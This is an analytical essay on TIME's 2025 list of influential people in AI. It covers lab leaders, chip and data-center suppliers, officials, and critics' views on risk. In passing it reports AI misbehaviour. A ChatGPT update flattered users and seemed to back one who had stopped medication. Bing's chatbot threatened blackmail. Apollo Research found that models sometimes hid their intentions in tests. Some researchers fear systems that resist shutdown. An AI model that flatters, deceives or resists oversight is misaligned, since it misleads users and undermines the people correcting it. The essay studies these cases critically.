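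Jang's profile is the most informative about any frontier lab. She led the team that decided how OpenAI's models should behave, including what they should refuse. She joined the company in late 2021 after working at Google and Dropbox, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TIME Names Two Korean-American Women Among 100 Most Influential People in AI* (2025). She told Booth that employees of AI labs should not be "the arbiters of what people can and can't create". In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that allowed many requests the company had previously refused, including cartoons of Hitler and of the 9/11 attacks. Jang denied that the Trump administration had influenced the looser rules. When TIME tried to reproduce such images in August, the model refused.

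Booth also recounted how a ChatGPT update failed. OpenAI's researchers had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses to train the model to predict which answers would please them. On 25 April the company released an update based on this method. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger, and seemed to support one who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

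The company's published rules for its models already included "Don't be sycophantic", but Jang admitted that it had no test good enough to catch a violation. Experts who tried the model before release thought something "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that outsiders shouldn't assume a company checks for a behavior just because it claims to care about it. By the time of the interview, OpenAI was trying to write a test for every principle in its rules. This profile is better evidence than most because Booth had an admission from the person responsible, a critic who knew the company, and TIME's own trial of the product. Jang has since moved to OpenAI Labs, where she leads work on new ways of using AI, according to PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang*, a fan site and so a weak source.

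Meta had recently hired two of its three honorees in the contest for staff that Jacobs described in his letter. In June 2025 the company invested $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI and also recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported. Wang led Meta Superintelligence Labs with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub. TIME had named both men before in other roles, Wang in 2023 as the head of Scale. Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that is smarter than humans.

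Shortly before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote a policy paper warning that superintelligence could be this century's "nuclear bomb". Booth observed that Wang was now helping to build it at a company with more than 3 billion users. Wang could hold both positions consistently if, for example, he believed somebody would build it anyway, but the entry doesn't include his explanation. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) lists him as Meta's chief AI officer, working on its Llama models.

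Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, was chief product officer at Anthropic. Billy Perrigo wrote that the company's model, Claude, trailed its rivals in flashy features but had become a favorite for work, above all through the programming tool Claude Code. He took the company's growth as a sign that Krieger's strategy was working. Its annualized revenue had quadrupled to $4 billion in the first half of 2025. But Perrigo cited the same growth in his entry on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and revenue can't show how much of the success is due to Krieger, Amodei, or researchers who weren't on the list.

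### The people who supplied money, chips and buildings

Much of what TIME credited to the suppliers was still under construction, or only a promise, in August 2025.

| Honoree | What TIME credited | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Backing Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project for OpenAI | Son had pledged to raise $100 billion; Crusoe Energy was to build the first phase in Texas |
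| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Supplying AI chips while managing the rivalry between Washington and Beijing | An August deal let Nvidia sell some chips to China and gave the US government 15% of the revenue |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC | Making advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD, and $165 billion for American factories | TSMC had added $100 billion of this in March |
| Tareq Amin, Humain | Leading Saudi Arabia's new state-owned AI company | Humain launched in May and signed with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Qualcomm within days |
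| Strive Masiyiwa, Cassava Technologies | Expanding Africans' access to computing power | A South African data center was about to open; Cassava planned others in four countries |

DeepSeek's $6 million and Stargate's $500 billion measure different things, though news reports often compare them. The $6 million is the rent for a single training run, while the $500 billion is a budget for buildings and equipment that OpenAI would use for years, including to serve its customers. R1 therefore did not show that Stargate was a waste, but it gave investors a reason to ask what the money was for. Son's answer was that AI would be "10,000 times smarter" than people within a decade, though he offered no way to measure that.

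Nvidia is the one company that connects nearly all of these people. It bought chips from Wei's factories and sold them to Amin, and it was Masiyiwa's partner in South Africa. Ren's chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, which TIME mentioned in its entry on Andy Jassy, were attempts to do without Nvidia. These connections are stronger evidence of Huang's influence than Nvidia's share price, which reflects what investors expect.

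### Cloudflare and the copying of web pages

Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and surges in traffic. About 18 months before the list, media executives began complaining to him that AI companies were copying articles to train their models without paying. Prince told Perrigo that he rolled his eyes at first. He then checked ten years of Cloudflare's traffic data and concluded that it had become ten times as hard for news sites to get visitors from Google. Getting visitors from chatbots was harder still. Prince argued that publishers lose their reason to write articles if people read an AI's summary and never visit the page.

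In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, by default. Its network covers about a fifth of the internet. Prince also wanted Cloudflare to run a marketplace where website owners set a price for letting AI companies copy their pages and Cloudflare takes a fee. He claimed that most of the leading AI companies, which are also his customers, welcomed the block because none wanted to pay for material that a competitor got for free. In August Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of copying from sites whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away. Perplexity denied this and called the accusation a "sales pitch".

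Perplexity had a point about the incentive, since Prince's traffic figures come from his own company, which stood to profit from the remedy. TIME was not neutral either. As Perrigo disclosed, it was among the publishers that welcomed the block. It also licenses its journalism to OpenAI and would benefit from a market in which AI companies pay for articles. The traffic figures may still be right, but they need checking by someone with no financial stake in them.

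Other honorees were in court over the same question. Steve Huffman's Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. In June it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had trained on the posts without permission, a claim Anthropic disputed. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, David Holz's image-generation company, the same month, alleging copyright infringement. Midjourney's lawyers argued that training is "fair use", an exception in American copyright law.

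### What the lab chiefs said about risk

Of the four best-known lab chiefs, only Amodei has a profile that reports a warning. Perrigo wrote that Amodei had warned of AI eliminating jobs and was one of the few AI chief executives to oppose a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. Perrigo also noted that Anthropic argued for regulation while racing to build ever larger systems. In May 2025 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who was also on the list, decided under a voluntary company policy that the new model, Claude 4, required stricter safety measures than earlier ones.

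Altman's entry covers Stargate, OpenAI's attempt to become a for-profit company, and the GPT-5 model, which he compared to a "Ph.D.-level expert". His views on risk appear in Perrigo's report on the race to AGI, in the same issue. Altman expected the first AGI during Trump's second term. In a June essay he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and argued against the view that superintelligence would end human life. He also admitted that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go.

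Booth's entry on Elon Musk reports that an earlier version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had praised Adolf Hitler, and that xAI apologized and deactivated the update. The entry includes no opinion from Musk about risk. xAI had also signed a contract worth nearly $200 million with the Defense Department. Zuckerberg's entry mentions no risks or failures. Booth quoted his hope that people would use superintelligence through smart glasses that "see what we see, hear what we hear".

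These omissions are weak evidence of how the companies view AI's risks. Perrigo wrote in his report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all founded on the belief that AI improving itself could go terribly wrong, but an 80-word entry on Altman has no room for that. Liang's profile doesn't mention risk either, yet in September 2026 DeepSeek was due to brief the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 鉅亨網.

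## What the policymakers, researchers and critics on the list said about risk

The honorees who warned most about AI in 2025 worked mainly outside the companies that build it. Officials had more power to respond, but TIME's profiles of them are largely about the fear that another country would get ahead.

### Officials in Washington and Brussels

Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, as Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that let him remain a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and he did not run a department.

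Sacks argued that China would exploit any rule that slowed American companies. TIME reported that in January 2025 he called it "unacceptable to any American" for China to outcompete the US in AI. In May he helped Trump on a tour of the Middle East, where the US agreed to a large data-center project in the UAE and a chip and data-center deal with Saudi Arabia that TIME put at $600 billion. In July he and other advisers presented the White House's AI Action Plan, which recommended loosening restrictions on AI, including environmental rules.

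His argument holds only if winning the race is safe. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, as several researchers on the list fear, the winner gains nothing. The race could also do harm before anyone wins it. In the same issue of TIME, Billy Perrigo described a simulation in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers role-played the race. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That result depended on the moderator's assumptions, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how real governments would behave.

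Sacks also opposed regulation by the states. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support from the proposed block on state AI laws, citing children's safety and Nashville's music industry, and the block failed. Sacks then played a large part in a December executive order limiting state rules, according to Time's *David Sacks* (2026). The order was weaker than the block Blackburn had helped to stop, because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

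He left the post in March 2026, when he reached the time limit for special government employees, and Time names no successor. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Trump still seems to listen to him. He reportedly advised Trump to postpone an order on government testing of AI models, and less than two weeks later Trump signed a version with a shorter period of early access.

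Henna Virkkunen had more formal authority, as the executive vice-president responsible for technology at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and so for applying the AI Act, the EU's comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* lists her term as 2024–2029, and she still holds the post. In April 2025 she presented a plan to build five "gigafactories", very large computing centers for AI, and to simplify the EU's rules. Desmarais reported that TIME also credited her with persuading AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice meant to make compliance easier.

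The official in charge of Europe's AI law spent much of the year trying to make it lighter. Her worry about overregulation was already known before she took office, when CEPA contrasted it with the combative approach of her predecessor, Thierry Breton. A law that companies can follow may protect people better than a stricter one they can't, but a voluntary code depends on companies being willing to sign it.

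### Clara Chappaz and the Paris summit

Jacobs named Clara Chappaz, France's first AI minister, among those warning about the technology, but her record fits that description poorly. She joined the government in September 2024 from La French Tech, the state's start-up program, where she had persuaded more than 700 start-ups to sign a pact on gender equality, Euronews (2024) reported.

As minister she presented the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Safety (INESIA) and Dare AI, a plan to spread AI throughout the French economy by 2030. TIME also praised her, according to Desmarais, for campaigning against "sovereignty washing", in which American cloud companies market their services as if Europeans controlled them.

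France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about catastrophic risks. In Paris, more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries discussed a wider range of subjects, including jobs and the environment, with much more emphasis on investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private pledges for French AI and asked the EU to simplify its rules. US Vice-President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

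France and 57 other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Stuart Russell told TIME that it was "sort of a low-budget trade show in the end".

Macron chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, so Chappaz shouldn't be held mainly responsible for its direction. But her government had turned a meeting about safety toward investment, and her short TIME entry contains no warning about AI itself. Her stated worry was French dependence on foreign companies. INESIA, which exists to test AI systems, is the best evidence for Jacobs's description. Harry Booth, who wrote the entry, presented INESIA as a way to build public trust, which would also help a government that wanted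 more people to use AI.

Chappaz left office in October 2025, and the *Clara Chappaz* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Naïma Moutchou as her immediate successor. Chappaz has been France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI since December 2025, according to The Big Whale's *Clara Chappaz*. As ambassador, she negotiates for France at bodies such as the G7 and the UN but no longer makes domestic policy, according to Paris Blockchain Week's *Clara Chappaz*.

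### Russell and Bengio on losing control

In his report on the race to AGI, Perrigo explained why some researchers fear losing control of advanced AI. Developers train a neural network on data instead of writing its rules by hand, so they can't tell from the code what it will try to do. Training can make a model act like a helpful assistant but can't guarantee that it always will. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail a professor and tried to persuade a journalist to divorce his wife. The chatbot could not carry out its threats, but the AI researcher Connor Leahy asked what would happen if a system far more capable than human experts had the same flaw.

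The weakest part of this argument is the step from Bing's threats to a disaster, because the chatbot may only have been imitating text from its training. Marius Hobbhahn, another honoree, had more direct evidence. According to TIME, his organization, Apollo Research, found in December 2024 that AI models sometimes hid their intentions in test scenarios. That makes the fear more plausible, though tests designed to provoke deception can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

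Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned since 2013 that building systems more intelligent than people without knowing how to control them could destroy civilization. He is less certain than Sam Altman that such systems are near. He told TIME's Tharin Pillay that there was a 50 percent chance that AGI would arrive too slowly to satisfy investors, and only a 30 percent chance that current methods could produce it. He still called the risks "completely unacceptable". Even a 30 percent chance of building something nobody can control is very high if everyone could die as a result. Russell compared humanity to passengers on an untested airplane that can never land and must never fail.

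He wants governments to block the release of any frontier system whose developer can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He doubts they will act without a major disaster, but points out that countries have cooperated to repair the ozone layer and prohibit human cloning. Both were easier cases because the companies involved had much less to lose than AI companies do. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and few companies expected to get rich from cloning people.

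In 2025 Russell was building a lobby, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He told Pillay that more than a hundred organizations worked on AI ethics and safety but had "no collective voice". The association's first conference, a week before the Paris summit, drew more than 700 people in person and 1,400 online. Speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa.

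Russell wanted to bring together people who study bias, misinformation and labor with those who worry about losing control of AI. He considers the division artificial because both groups want to stop AI from hurting people. He has evidence for this view, since he gets four or five emails a day from people who seem to be experiencing psychosis and believe that their chatbot is conscious. The two groups may still want different laws, because testing a model for racial bias won't show whether it would resist being switched off.

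Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks and developing beneficial AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit with nearly $30 million in funding. It aims to build powerful non-agentic AI, which can answer questions but doesn't pursue goals by acting in the world. TIME reported that Bengio hopes this AI will speed up science and keep more autonomous systems in check.

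A system without goals of its own is attractive because it should have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. However, a developer can turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to software that acts on its answers. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to build agents. LawZero's funding was less than a third of any of the nine-figure offers Meta reportedly made to individual researchers.

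Daniel Kokotajlo, a returning honoree, wrote the essay *AI 2027* with several co-authors. *AI 2027* predicted that by 2027 AI models would train successors smarter than human geniuses in every field, which could then wipe people out. Kokotajlo called this a best guess and only one scenario. Vance said he had read the essay, but according to TIME the Trump administration remained skeptical of such risks and thought losing to China was the bigger danger.

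### Rules, privacy, wages and diplomacy

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford, asked for less than Russell did. In June 2025 she published a report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommending transparency, independent oversight and whistleblower protection, as TIME reported. These measures would help outsiders find problems without necessarily stopping a company from releasing a model. They are useful whichever risks turn out to be real, but they do little to prevent Russell's worst case if the first clear sign of danger comes too late. Li had a business interest in AI. She runs World Labs, which raised $230 million to build models of the three-dimensional world, and TIME's footnotes to her entry disclose investments in the company by Salesforce and Marc Benioff.

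In June, Latanya Sweeney's lab at Harvard released MyPrivacyPolls, a tool for whistleblowers to pass on information anonymously. Sweeney became known for studying re-identification, the matching of supposedly anonymous records to real people, and Harvard University credits her early research with founding the field of data privacy. She also developed k-anonymity, a safeguard that requires each person's identifying details in a dataset to match those of at least k − 1 others. If k is five, those details alone can't narrow a record down to fewer than five people. More recently, she co-wrote a framework for smaller companies to share data for AI without giving up privacy. Her concern depends less on forecasts than Russell's, because organizations already hold the data.

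Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies what would happen if computers could do nearly all human work. If a machine can do a job for less, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and the gains go to whoever owns the machines. The economy could grow while most people became poorer. Perez, in *UVA Darden's Anton Korinek Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*, quoted Korinek as saying, "We are not prepared."

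Korinek expected AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science, and regarded mass impoverishment as a worst case. He wanted stronger social safety nets, and told Perez that America needed broad public support for AI to keep its technological lead. That argument gives someone with Sacks's priorities a reason to care about workers. In June he joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies whose effects he studies.

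Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was trying to give China a place in international talks on safety. When government safety institutes met in November 2024, China was absent because it had no national body. Xue and his colleagues announced the China AI Safety and Development Association shortly before the Paris summit, TIME reported. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the association's emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of advanced AI, but warned of challenges at home and growing geopolitical tension.

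The association weakens Sacks's argument a little, because it shows that influential people in China also wanted to manage the risks. It doesn't show that Chinese companies would slow down. Xue was still making the case in July 2026, when he discussed AI's risks and China's responsibility for global governance in an interview with *People's Daily*, according to Pekingnology.

### Pope Leo XIV and Peter Thiel

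TIME listed Leo XIV as a Thinker for his moral argument about AI and the size of his audience. Soon after becoming pope in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name in honor of Leo XIII, who responded to the first industrial revolution. He said AI posed "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor", Catholic News Agency reported.

Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a papal letter of 1891, was about the needs of industrial workers. TIME wrote in its online profile that he had "railed against" an economic system that turned workers into commodities, according to America Magazine (2025). But as Catholic News Agency pointed out, he rejected socialism as well as unrestrained markets and wanted competing interests to cooperate.

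Pope Leo XIV is a similar critic. In June he praised AI's potential in health care and science, but worried about its effect on "humanity's openness to truth and beauty" and warned that people could use it for selfish gain or to provoke conflict. Catholic teaching treats work as part of human dignity, so Korinek's safety nets would address only part of his concern. TIME, as quoted in America Magazine, described him as a possible "spiritual counterweight" to Silicon Valley. He leads a church of 1.4 billion people but can't make any government regulate AI.

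Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, has nearly the opposite fear to Russell's. He has long argued that progress has stalled in most fields outside computing, partly because of excessive caution. In September 2025, the month after the list came out, he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks the Antichrist might once have looked like a mad scientist but no longer would. Thiel thinks the modern danger is someone who uses fear of catastrophe to gain power and stop science. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026.

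Theology aside, Thiel has a point, since any authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere could abuse that power. But the transparency rules Li recommended are far from that kind of authority. Thiel's TIME entry is about his network, which includes Sacks and Vance, and Fortune's *Peter Thiel* counts more than a dozen key associates from his ventures who carried his outlook into the federal government. These ties show that he had access, but not that he was responsible for any particular policy.

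### Consent and creative work

Natasha Lyonne, Refik Anadol and Rick Rubin all used AI in their work, but only Lyonne's profile discusses at length whether other artists had agreed to it. TIME reported that her film studio uses Marey, a video model trained on fully licensed data, to change details in footage and cut the cost of visual effects. Licensing addresses the complaint about copying but doesn't help effects artists whose work the model replaces. Lyonne admitted that AI could take jobs and do them badly, and said, "That would be lame." Anadol trained his system for the cover on TIME's own archive, so the magazine could give permission for its covers. His entry doesn't explain where the data for his other work came from. Rubin used Anthropic's Claude to write a book about programming in ordinary language, drawing on the *Tao Te Ching*. That text is out of copyright, but living writers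 whose work helped train models like Claude may object.

### Who could act on these concerns

The table sorts the main concerns by the harm people feared. Some honorees appear more than once, and the last column includes people who could act on a concern even if they didn't share it.

| Concern | Honorees who raised it | Honorees with some power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Russell, Bengio, Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn | Virkkunen, through the AI Act; Oliver Ilott, through Britain's testing institute; Alex Bores, a New York legislator |
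| Jobs | Korinek, Leo XIV, Senator Chris Murphy | Murphy, with one Senate vote; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, for unionized performers |
| Concentration of power | Chappaz, the journalist Karen Hao | Virkkunen and Chappaz, through public policy |
| Creative rights | Lyonne, Blackburn, Ed Newton-Rex | Blackburn, in the Senate; Crabtree-Ireland, through contracts |
| Falling behind rivals | Sacks, Virkkunen, Chris Lehane | Sacks, Virkkunen, the US trade official Jeffrey Kessler |

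The people who feared falling behind had by far the most power. Sacks had the president's attention, Virkkunen had a plan for new computing centers, and Kessler oversaw export controls. Doug Matty was responsible for Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that this "arms race" thinking was flawed and that armed forces should keep their established safety standards, but she had no authority over the contracts.

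Officials in poorer countries had their own version of the fear. Bosun Tijani wanted to give 3 million Nigerians technical skills by 2027, and had trained nearly 300,000 when the list came out. Paula Ingabire's ministry in Rwanda secured a $7.5 million partnership with the Gates Foundation for a center to develop uses of AI in farming, health and education. Most of the officials TIME chose wanted more AI, which is unsurprising because governments usually appoint technology ministers to promote technology.

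Few officials worked on loss of control. Ilott's institute received another £240 million in June 2025, more than eight times LawZero's funding, but its role was to test models and advise. Bores had drafted a bill that would require safety reports from AI developers and impose civil penalties for failures. New York's legislature had passed it, but the governor had not yet signed it when the list appeared.

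On jobs, Murphy accused leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the public that could end in mass unemployment, but nobody on the list ran a treasury or labor ministry that could pay for Korinek's safety nets. Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, could do more, though for fewer people. After a strike by 2,600 video-game workers, the union won a contract that protects creative rights as well as jobs by requiring transparency, consent and payment for AI replicas of performers. Newton-Rex could only offer companies a certificate for using licensed data, which about 20 small developers had earned.

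Concentration of power was the concern with the least authority behind it. In her book *Empire of AI*, Hao argued that Altman had made many ethical compromises in pursuit of power, but as a journalist she could not break up a company. Virkkunen and Chappaz wanted Europe to depend less on American technology, which could move power to European companies without spreading it much more widely.

One concern not in the table led to a law. In 2023, Elliston Berry's classmates used an AI app to make fake nude images of her, and her school and the police did little. She and her mother worked with Senator Ted Cruz on the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Berry held no office, but the harm to her was obvious, the remedy was narrow, and nobody could plausibly argue that removing the images would help China win the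 AI race.
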